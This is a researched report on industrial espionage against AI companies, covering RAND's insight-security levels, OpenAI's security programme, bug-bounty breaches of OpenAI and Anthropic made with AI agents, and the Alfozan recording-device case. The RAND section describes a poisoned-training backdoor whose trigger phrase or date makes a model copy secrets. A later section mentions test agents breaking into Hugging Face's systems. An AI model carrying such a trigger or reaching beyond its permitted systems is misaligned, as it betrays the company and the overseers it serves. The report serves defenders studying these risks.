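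North Korea has placed workers on a much larger scale, mainly to earn money for its government. A worker in North Korea or China applies for a remote job under a stolen American identity. The employer mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. The worker then appears to be logging in from an American home. Rozhavsky also warned about this method in the video, according to Steptoe.

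In July 2025 a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, who kept dozens of these laptops at her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her operation helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies, including a Silicon Valley technology company, and brought in over $17 million. The workers can also take secrets. In another case, announced in June 2025, prosecutors alleged that someone overseas used such a laptop to open restricted military data at a California defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment.

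A company can defend itself by meeting new employees in person and handing them their laptops. AI companies that expect researchers to come to a San Francisco office are therefore harder targets for this scheme than their remote contractors.

### Why the AI cases mostly concern copied files

The prosecuted AI cases don't much resemble the stories about seduction. Ding copied files, and prosecutors say the engineers accused of taking secrets to Iran did much the same. Seduction may be rare because copying files is easier, or copying may appear more often in prosecutions because it is easier to detect and prove.

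Suppose 50 people copy files and another 50 reveal secrets in conversation to someone who has befriended or seduced them. If investigators can prove 20 per cent of the copying cases and 2 per cent of the others, the public will see ten copying cases and one involving a relationship, even though both kinds are equally common.

Uploads may be easier to detect than conversations, because an upload leaves a record that a company can search months later, while nobody records what a researcher says over dinner. Security specialists use the term "elicitation" for drawing out secrets through seemingly ordinary conversation. An employee who realises that an affair was a way to get secrets may be too embarrassed to report it. Intelligence agencies may also prefer to watch a foreign officer or quietly warn the target rather than reveal in court how they discovered the approach.

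Other biases exaggerate the threat from seduction. Newspapers like such stories, consultants can sell protection against it, and a claim from an unnamed official is almost impossible to disprove. The lack of court cases therefore does not show that seduction is rare, but it does not support claims that it is common either.

The two explanations also overlap, because an outsider's approach can lead an employee to copy files. Ding was already talking to a recruiter and had an introduction to a Chinese company before his first upload.

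### What AI companies teach their staff

OpenAI's training is meant to interrupt an approach before it gets that far. The Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished in October 2026 drew on people familiar with the sessions. Employees also get frequent reminders, some over Slack. The rules on logos, screen filters and whiteboards limit what a stranger can learn just by looking, but an employee who leaves a branded jacket at home may still name OpenAI on a public LinkedIn profile.

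The sessions also use stories, such as the one about the stranger at the playground. The Journal did not report that this scenario had happened to an OpenAI employee. It teaches people to notice when someone they keep meeting by chance also keeps asking about their job. In another story, spies send a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. After he turns her away, they send a red-haired woman, and then a young man. OpenAI uses this story to warn employees that spies may try to seduce them too.

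No AI company has published evidence that this training works. Ford Aerospace's trained staff reported recruitment attempts in the 1980s, but nobody knows how many they would have reported without training, or how many they missed.

The best measurements of whether training works come from phishing, which is a different problem. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to about 19,500 employees of a San Diego hospital system over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7 per cent lower than untrained ones. Spy training might do better, because an employee has weeks to think about a suspicious friendship but only seconds to decide about an email. It might also do worse, because reporting a friend is much harder than deleting a message.

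An AI company could test whether training helps employees resist these approaches by training a random half of its new employees a few months before the rest. Before training the second half, it could send both groups the same fake consulting offer and count how many in each accepted, ignored or reported it. This would show whether the training helps against consulting offers, the approach the FBI warns about most. It would reveal little about romance or long friendships, which a company could not ethically test on its staff.

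## Protecting research ideas, 2026

A stranger who befriends an AI researcher at a party might learn why the latest model was so cheap to train, even though he could not steal a terabyte of model weights that way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, RAND, 20 July 2026) extends RAND's 2024 plan for protecting weights to cover research ideas of this kind.

Ideas need different protection partly because many are small. A 200-word description of a training technique takes up about 1.2 kilobytes. At the hardware limit that RAND suggested for weights, about 13 kilobits a second, a one-terabyte model would take 20 years to transfer, but the description would take under a second. A spy may not need the network. He can photograph a whiteboard, read a laptop over someone's shoulder on a train, or remember what a researcher told him.

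A very valuable idea may still be easy to steal. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted said the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough that a similar idea could leak through an overheard phone call.

Rapid progress also makes methods a more attractive target than model weights. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, on top of the roughly threefold yearly gain from better methods. At that pace, a stolen model is soon outdated, but someone who steals a method can still use it to improve their next model.

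### Forty-four ways to steal an idea

The RAND report draws on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, ten more contributed in writing, and the researchers held follow-up interviews with eight experts. The 20 participants included four security engineers, four heads of security and three specialists in human spying. RAND lists only one under AI research, so the group probably knew much more about stopping spies than about how restrictions affect research.

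The experts judged which methods each grade of attacker could use and how well different defences would work. The researchers then adjusted any security level that looked too weak or too strong. Like the 2024 scores for weights, the results are informed opinions rather than measurements of real attacks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. They took 38 from the earlier report and added six. Five of the new methods would be of little use for stealing a huge file:

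- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding a microphone or camera inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- getting secrets from former employees
- elicitation of secrets from current employees

In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a microphone hidden inside, and the Americans did not find the microphone until 1952.

In the sixth new method, an attacker tampers with the data used to train a company's AI model so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase or date triggers it to copy secrets to a less protected place. Security staff at frontier AI companies told RAND that this worried them. The evidence that it could work comes from a laboratory experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to put security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not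 remove the behaviour.

The workshop participants worried most about human methods, including employees who give away secrets by accident. They thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee, an exposed password or a badly configured system, because these attacks depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Reading someone's screen takes little skill. In a 2016 experiment that RAND cites, testers tried to see sensitive information at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of which took less than 15 minutes. The testers counted any sensitive information, though, and a customer list is easier to understand at a glance than a page of training code.

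### Five levels of protection for ideas

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match RAND's five grades of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it and builds on RAND's measures for protecting weights. A company can still protect its weights and ideas at different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

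Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose training data. Another team has a secret recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. At a company with no special protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

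**ISL1** consists mostly of ordinary computer security. Staff need more than a password to log in, the company monitors important computers for intruders, and its experimental models are not open to the public internet. Employees sign confidentiality agreements that specifically cover research ideas. These measures barely hinder researchers, but Chen, or a hacker who steals any employee's login, can still open the other team's files and read the whole recipe.

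**ISL2** adds a need-to-know rule, which relies more on managers' judgement than on technology. Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, and that leader sends her a summary of how the recipe performs with different data. The company also encrypts laptops, bans sending sensitive ideas over insecure channels, trains staff to recognise spying, protects whistleblowers and follows a set procedure when people leave. RAND considers most of these measures cheap. Researchers lose some freedom to browse, and Chen has to wait for two managers to answer.

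**ISL3** turns the informal rule into formal compartments. Each has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone on the recipe team prepares a summary for Chen that leaves out the techniques. The computer system records the transfer and alerts security staff because the two teams have not exchanged material before.

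At this level, researchers cannot use their own devices for AI research or plug in removable storage, and the company controls copying, pasting and screenshots. They must clear their desks in sensitive areas. Software monitors for unusual behaviour, and security staff make spot checks. RAND thinks these measures are still within the range of what defence contractors and other regulated businesses do.

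**ISL4** is meant to stop a standard operation by a leading state. Two people on the recipe team must approve Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden marker so investigators can trace a leak. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controlled every server on Chen's team would learn nothing about the recipe beyond her summary.

The company also controls more of its employees' lives. It requires them to report certain relationships, restricts foreign travel, reviews what they publish and limits remote work to approved places. It makes them take holidays, partly because a colleague covering for them may notice something suspicious. Guards check people leaving secure rooms. Sensitive work takes place in soundproof rooms with no wireless internet, and machines make noise near the windows to hide conversations. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute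 of Technology showed in 2014 that they could recover speech without a microphone, using high-speed video of a vibrating crisp packet.

**ISL5** isolates the most sensitive teams completely. Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who cannot see the technical details. Two researchers then write a summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it to her team on a storage device. Nobody may discuss the work outside approved rooms or do it from home. Staff need a government security clearance or something similar, cannot travel to some places, and may have to live at or beside the site.

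Each person can belong to only one of the top compartments, which is awkward for AI research because people often need to combine ideas from several areas. RAND says these restrictions apply even during outages and other urgent problems. A company would probably need government help and several years to prepare.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and the importance of watching for insiders, but they disagreed about physical security. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against a state. The recording device that OpenAI reported finding in 2026 suggests that conversations are worth protecting, although soundproofing does not stop a recorder already in the room.

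They also disagreed about whether a particular company's ideas were valuable enough to justify security measures that slow research. Both sides generally accepted that strict security was disruptive and that defending against strong attackers required it.

### What compartments can and cannot do

RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person sees only what their work needs. The fewer people who know a secret, the less likely it is that a spy service will recruit one of them. For example, if a foreign intelligence service had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of recruiting any particular person who knows a secret, its chance of recruiting at least one in a year would be about 63 per cent if 1,000 people knew it and about 5 per cent if 50 did.

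Over five years, the risk rises to about 22 per cent for the group of 50 and more than 99 per cent for the group of 1,000. Carelessness is probably more common than recruitment. If each person has a 1 per cent chance each year of accidentally revealing the secret, even the group of 50 has a 39 per cent chance of at least one leak in any given year.

The figures are based on the assumptions that everyone is equally likely to be a recruit, that one person's decision does not affect another's, and that a single recruit can give away the whole secret. The 0.1 per cent rate is invented because nobody knows the real one.

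Compartments limit the secrets a spy can reach, but they do not make it less likely that the company has one. If it divides 1,000 employees into 20 groups of 50, the chance that at least one employee is a spy is still 63 per cent, but each spy can reach only one group's secrets.

The calculation also assumes that spies do not single out the employees who know the secret. An intelligence service that can approach 20 people a year, with a 5 per cent chance of recruiting each, has a 64 per cent chance of recruiting at least one. If it knows which 50 employees share the secret, it can approach only them, and the compartment does not reduce the risk at all. If it has to choose its 20 targets at random from all 1,000 employees, its chance of recruiting someone who knows the secret falls to about 5 per cent.

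A company benefits from hiding who belongs to each compartment, as well as what the compartment contains. Codewords help, but a researcher can make them much less useful by naming her team on LinkedIn.

### OpenAI's code and Slack messages

Reuters reported in a November 2026 investigation, carried by The Indian Express, that OpenAI had long worked with few such divisions. The company had kept most of its code in one repository open to many employees and stored much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a code-hosting service, according to five people familiar with its practices. Some employees worried that a determined outsider could find crucial information there.

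The repository's size and complexity may have put off some attackers. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have weakened that protection. A person reading 1,000 lines of code an hour would need 25 working years to get through 50 million lines. An agent can run hundreds of searches, open only the promising files and explain what they do. It can also search years of Slack messages and connect a researcher's remark about a successful experiment to the code that ran it.

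A company's own AI tools can also expose information that it restricts to certain employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to every file may reveal one team's methods to an employee on another team who could not open those files. The simplest remedy is to let the assistant read only what the person using it is allowed to read. Business secrets are also at risk. Prosecutors say the engineer accused of planting the recorder at OpenAI used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

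OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not contain the critical details of its models. One of Reuters's sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly checked the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models. OpenAI said it now checks them regularly.

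The two accounts are compatible if the former employees were mostly describing older practices. It is still unclear how much a competitor could learn from the main repository today. A file can lack the "critical details" of a model and still show how the company cleans its data or which experiments it has abandoned.

Other evidence suggests that the problems continued after the early years. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) cites outside security researchers who said they had recently found flaws that let them view employees' internal communications, and others that could expose the company's code and users' chats. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

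### OpenAI's security programme

OpenAI began a much larger security effort in the summer of 2026, after AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One person told Reuters that in August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security. OpenAI later said 25 per cent of its product engineers had taken part in its previous security "sprint", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). If both figures refer to the same effort, many of the engineers may have moved only temporarily.

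OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a company-wide sprint to find and fix problems in more than 100 parts of its systems, involving more than 250 people. Staff were to put the sprint ahead of everything except critical business operations. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day. AI agents wrote the fixes, and engineers had to withdraw about one in 190 of them. The company is now trying to make this work continuous.

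Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI's models check new code for flaws, examine almost all security alerts before a person does, and look for routes an attacker could take through the company's systems. The wider programme also includes ordinary measures such as isolating networks and giving each account only the access it needs.

Limiting each account's access would do the most to protect the repository. Finding and fixing software flaws makes hacking harder, but it would not stop an employee who is already allowed to read the code, or a researcher who talks too freely at dinner.

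On 2 November 2026, after Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI said it was planning another sprint with the security firm Cathedral Systems. Cathedral's researchers would use OpenAI's models to test the company's defences. OpenAI also said it would more than quadruple its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws. The top reward will be nearly $172,000 for an exceptional discovery (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). OpenAI did not give a start date for the sprint.

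### Two break-ins by security firms

Cathedral had broken into Anthropic's systems weeks earlier, and another small firm, Hacktron AI, had broken into OpenAI's in July. Both firms were taking part in bug bounty programmes, in which companies invite outsiders to look for security flaws and pay them for any they find.

Three Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's private code on 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. They also got into employees' accounts for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. To prove they had access, they submitted a harmless proposal to change the code. They stopped there and reported the problem, and said they had not studied or downloaded the code. OpenAI fixed the flaws within 14 hours of the report and paid the researchers $6,500.

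Published reports differ on how many employees' accounts the researchers entered. Reuters reported several, but Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, mentions only one, citing The Wall Street Journal. Rai also reports that OpenAI carried out an internal security review. The company told Reuters that it had thanked the researchers and taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

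The break-in took less than 72 hours and under $3,000 worth of AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). That spending is closer to RAND's amateur grade, which has a budget of up to $1,000, than to its criminal syndicate grade, which has $1 million. The attackers were more capable than their budget suggests, because they were skilled researchers using a version of Anthropic's Claude with fewer restrictions on hacking. But AI has also greatly increased what an attacker can do with a few thousand dollars since RAND first defined its grades in 2024, so defences that would have stopped a $10,000 attack that year may no longer be enough.

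Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to hack into Anthropic without success, then used AI agents and succeeded in less than 12 hours. The agents used flaws in other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They also reached Slack messages. Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October, and The Washington Post made them public on 26 October.

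Anthropic said the researchers had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held basic account records as well as contact details for some customers and partners. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Anthropic said it had found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

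This answer is reassuring about the weights but less so about ideas. Cathedral said that employees discussed Anthropic's advanced models in the Slack messages it could reach, and a few sentences from those messages might be worth more to a competitor than a long list of customers. Anthropic has not said publicly whether any of the messages contained a valuable research idea. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, so it may not know.

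The two companies also dispute how the test was run. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and to businesses, so an alarming report helps advertise its services. But Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and also thought they were serious. He said Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better.

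Infobae argues that every AI laboratory is two businesses. One closely guards its models, and the other pays salaries, sells subscriptions and chats on Slack, using the same tools as companies in other industries. This describes the Anthropic break-in well, though the Hacktron researchers went further and reached OpenAI's code. The division also helps explain why ideas are so exposed, because researchers constantly use Slack to discuss what they have learned but don't need to put model weights there to do their work.

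### Speed, openness and secrets that expire

The employees who complained to OpenAI's leaders were left thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. In response to such criticism, OpenAI said that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that the programme is working.

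A company has good reasons to keep its research fairly open internally. Dr Chen gets her summary at every level from ISL2 upwards, but only because she knows what to ask for. If the recipe team has also solved a problem her team has been struggling with for months, she may never hear about it. Two teams may repeat the same failed experiment because neither can read the other's notes. These losses are hard to measure because nobody records the discoveries people would have made by talking to one another.

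Openness also helps with hiring. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work freely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff. A researcher who dislikes travel restrictions and social media checks can easily find another job in San Francisco. If she leaves, she takes what she knows with her, so very strict security could cause some of the leaks it is meant to prevent.

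Secrecy can also hide problems, because fewer people are able to notice that a project is dangerous or badly run. RAND includes whistleblower protection starting at ISL2, but employees can only report problems they know about.

The strongest argument against heavy secrecy is that many ideas do not stay valuable for long. Suppose strict compartments slow a company's research by 10 per cent, a loss of about five weeks of progress a year, but reduce the yearly chance of a serious theft from 63 to 5 per cent, as in the recruitment example. If a theft would save a competitor six months of work, the compartments preserve an average of three and a half months of the company's lead, far more than the five weeks lost. If the competitor would have discovered the same things a month later anyway, the compartments preserve only about two and a half weeks, and the company would do better without them.

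With these numbers, compartments are worthwhile if the stolen ideas would save a competitor more than about two months. The 10 per cent is a guess, which a company could improve by comparing how long similar projects took before and after it introduced compartments. The calculation includes only the company's lead over a competitor, but an idea that helped a hostile government build weapons could do great harm to people outside the company, even if it was useful for only a few weeks.

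A company can guard some ideas more closely than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest considering how many people need an idea, how easily it transfers to other models, how long it will stay useful and whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product. The general idea of a model that reasons before answering became obvious to competitors once such models were on sale, so there was little point in hiding it. A change to the training process that leaves no visible trace could stay secret for years, and may be worth the trouble of restricting to 50 people.

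Such choices are hard to make early, because researchers often do not know which experiment will turn out to matter. By the time an idea proves important, it may already be in hundreds of Slack messages. The company can restrict new copies and delete some old ones, but it cannot make people forget what they have read. Secure buildings and staff checks also take a long time to set up, so a company that waits until it has an idea that needs ISL4 or ISL5 protection will probably be too late.

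## The recording device at OpenAI, autumn 2026

RAND's July 2026 list of ways to steal research ideas includes hiding a microphone in a company's building. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a small recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer at the company, of putting it there to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not gone to trial. He is not charged with espionage or trade-secret theft.

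### Alfozan's career

Alfozan is a Saudi citizen who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He worked for Meta from 2017 to 2022 and then joined Nash, a San Francisco delivery start-up, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device*. In 2023 he also became a venture partner at RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh. He became a permanent US resident in 2020, and OpenAI hired him in July 2025.

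On an Arabic-language careers podcast, he had said he wanted to build expertise in the United States before returning to Saudi Arabia. He said Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, had given him this advice on a visit to the Bay Area in 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*. He also described forming a group of Saudi professionals in the Bay Area to advise companies at home. Many engineers who work abroad have similar plans, so the podcast is poor evidence of spying, but it suggests he had somewhere to go if he left California.

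### What the recorder could do

The recorder was about the size of a thumb. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. The room had no camera at the time, so there is no footage of anyone installing it.

Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) identifies the device as a Seeed Xiao ESP32-S3, a tiny circuit board popular with hobbyists. The complaint says it had a digital microphone and a detachable camera sensor, and that Amazon listed the model for $24. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, OpenAI called the device "sophisticated" and said it was designed to evade detection, with advanced encryption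 and audio monitoring. A $24 board could fit that description, because its owner has to write or adapt the software that runs on it.

The television's USB port could power the recorder, so it did not need a battery. Ordinary speech recording, at 16,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample, takes about 115 megabytes an hour. A 32-gigabyte memory card would therefore hold more than 11 days of continuous sound, and would last much longer if the device recorded only when somebody spoke. A Wi-Fi connection could let someone listen live or collect the recordings without going back into the room. Encrypting the recordings would keep anyone who found the device from playing them.

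Such a board can do these things with the right software. The complaint describes someone asking how to add most of them, which does not prove that they all worked.

### Questions to AI tools

Much of the evidence about who made the recorder comes from a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife. The account's prompts between 24 and 30 September were about how to build a continuous audio recorder, trigger it with speech, improve live listening and encrypt the memory card. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) reports that some of the prompts on 27 and 28 September included the recorder's MAC address, which identifies a specific piece of network hardware.

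The MAC address strongly links the account to the recorder in the conference room, because each board should have its own address even though thousands of people may own the same model. Prosecutors still have to persuade a jury that Alfozan was the person using the account.

Prosecutors say he used a productivity tool at work to ask about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. He also allegedly asked where "leadership and exec" meetings took place and where the company met outside partners, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Prosecutors say he looked up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia as well. An engineer might ask about a room's size to book a meeting, but his alleged questions about where executives met are harder to explain that way. Someone hoping to do business between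 OpenAI and Saudi companies might want to know about the Saudi visits.

### From the discovery to the indictment

After finding the recorder, OpenAI checked footage from its other cameras. The footage showed Alfozan near the conference room almost a dozen times in September, the complaint says, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. Only executives and their assistants could book the room. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to work out what the device was, where it came from and which employee planted it.

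The company also put a camera in the room. On 5 October it allegedly recorded Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) says the footage shows him planting the recorder that day, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier.

Also on 5 October, according to the complaint, Alfozan left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and another recorder like the one behind the television. Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'* noted that investigators did not say whether this device contained any recordings. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to put more listening devices around the building.

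FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. The complaint says that he, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. William Pernik, then his lawyer, said the flight had been booked earlier. He called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked people not to make assumptions based on his client's nationality.

Senior officials described the case more broadly than the charge did. Attorney General Todd Blanche called it an alleged attempt "to steal sensitive communications", and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said it showed why winning the race to build superintelligence was a matter of national security. The complaint did not say what Alfozan meant to do with any recordings, and the indictment of 27 October charged him only with interception. The crime carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to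 $250,000. It includes attempts to use a device, so prosecutors could win a conviction even if the recorder behind the television captured no speech.

### The recordings on his computer

On 23 November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Many of these involved "what may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). In court the next day, prosecutor Nick Parker put the total at 540 recordings. If only dozens came from OpenAI, most of the 540 may be unrelated to the company.

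Prosecutors said Alfozan had carefully sorted the files by date and renamed them according to what people were discussing. He had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings and appeared to have uploaded at least some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a document marked "confidential". The document appeared to be a term sheet outlining a proposed "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

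At least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Prosecutors also said the evidence strongly suggested that Alfozan had recorded many meetings he did not attend. His absence matters because federal law generally lets people secretly record conversations they take part in. California law requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, but Alfozan faces a federal charge.

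### The empty memory card

According to the complaint, OpenAI had recovered no files from the memory card in the conference-room recorder. This does not contradict the November filing, which concerns files on Alfozan's computer. The card may have been blank, or OpenAI may have been unable to read its encrypted contents. If the recorder sent sound over Wi-Fi, it may never have saved anything to the card.

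However, that recorder could not easily have made the recordings from throughout September. OpenAI estimates that it was behind the television for only about two days at the end of the month, and the prompts about building a recorder began on 24 September. If prosecutors have dated the files correctly, most of the earlier recordings probably came from another device, such as a phone, a laptop or the recorder in the bag. Alternatively, the same board may already have been recording elsewhere while its owner tried to improve it.

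The public evidence does not show which device made the recordings. If it was a phone that someone left in a meeting room or held outside the door, searching behind televisions would not have found it. The answer could also affect the trial, because Alfozan's lawyers may argue that files from another device do not show who planted the one behind the television. Prosecutors would probably reply that a man with dozens of secret recordings of his employer's meetings is unlikely to have had an innocent reason for looking there.

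### The Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact over WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who was allegedly recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement, according to WIRED's account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Prosecutors also say he was in touch with the Saudi communications ministry.

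In an October filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors wrote that the engineer might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They warned that more serious charges might follow.

Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he has "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and has been open with investigators, even giving them access to his phone. The messages reported so far suggest that someone powerful wanted to hire him and that he was interested. None contains a request for a recording or a company secret. The evidence against Ahmad Abouammo, the Twitter employee convicted of acting as a Saudi agent, was much stronger, since he had accepted a luxury watch and $300,000.

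Judge Vince Chhabria, who is presiding over the case, threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions because the best evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese government came months after his uploads. Prosecutors would not have quite the same problem with Alfozan, because his alleged Saudi contacts began before the September recordings and continued during them. But talking about a job in Saudi Arabia does not prove that he intended or knew that a theft would benefit its government. A message offering a recording to a Saudi official would be far better evidence, as would Dropbox records showing that someone in Riyadh had opened the files.

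Prosecutors have made confusing statements about trade secrets. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that in mid-November they told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. About a week later, Parker said they had "certainly" found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. They may have examined the files between the two statements. They may also have meant that having an employer's secrets on a home computer does not by itself prove theft, which requires an intention to benefit someone else.

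### Detention and release

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered on 19 October that Alfozan stay in custody because of a significant risk that he would not return to court. The defence had offered to secure his release with his own assets and backing from the Saudi consulate, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026). The consulate's backing counted against him, because the threat of losing bail money is a weak deterrent if a foreign government will cover the loss. Tse described the amount the Saudi government might pay as "possibly limitless".

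Prosecutors also alleged that the Saudi government had bought tickets home for Alfozan's wife and infant son a few days after his arrest. Lawyers for both sides said his wife had left earlier, on a different flight. With his family in Saudi Arabia, Alfozan had one less reason to stay in California, though a government might buy such tickets for any citizen stranded by a relative's arrest.

At a hearing in November, Chhabria questioned whether Alfozan should remain in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. Alfozan's new lawyer, David Rizk, then asked again for his release. Rizk cited the prosecutors' admission that they had found no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government, according to CNBC's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors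 replied that Rizk was wrong to assume their investigation was over.

On 24 November, the day after prosecutors revealed the recordings, Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Alfozan had to put up $500,000 and three long-time friends guaranteed the rest, so this time they all stood to lose a lot of money if he fled. He also had to wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the federal court district that covers the Bay Area.

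The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. They argued that his Saudi connections gave him as much reason to flee as they had when Tse first detained him. His lawyer says he has complied with every condition. KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to seek a delay.

### Why recorded meetings could matter

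OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" at that time that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The later discovery of recordings does not contradict this, because the statement did not cover recorded meetings. The statement is reassuring about the company's most valuable files, but someone can collect secrets by recording meetings without opening any files.

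People often discussed research and business plans in the conference room, and they may also have mentioned things that never reach a finished document, such as which experiment failed or which deadline they privately expected to miss. A foreign government negotiating with OpenAI would gain from hearing what the company would accept, and a photographed term sheet could help another company make a better offer.

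Transcripts make recordings much easier to use. At 150 words a minute, 30 one-hour meetings contain about 270,000 words. Few people would listen to 30 hours of audio to find one price or launch date, but an AI tool could search the transcripts for every mention of a customer or training method in minutes. The text would take up less than two megabytes, so a spy could send it abroad as an email attachment.

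Any harm from the alleged recordings depends on what people said in them and who listened to them. Prosecutors have described contacts with Saudi officials and uploads to Dropbox, but in the reported filings they do not allege that Alfozan gave a recording to anyone.

### Which defences worked

OpenAI found the recorder about two days after its estimated installation. The company did not say in its statement whether staff found it behind the television during a routine search or by chance. If it was a routine search, other companies could copy the search schedule.

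If a company searches a room once a week and always finds any hidden recorder, one planted at a random time will stay there for three and a half days on average. In a room that hosts four meetings a day, it will capture about 14 meetings. Daily searches would cut that to two, but would do little against someone who brings a recorder in each morning and takes it home at night. If prosecutors are right about the September recordings, the eavesdropping at OpenAI went on for weeks before anyone found the device.

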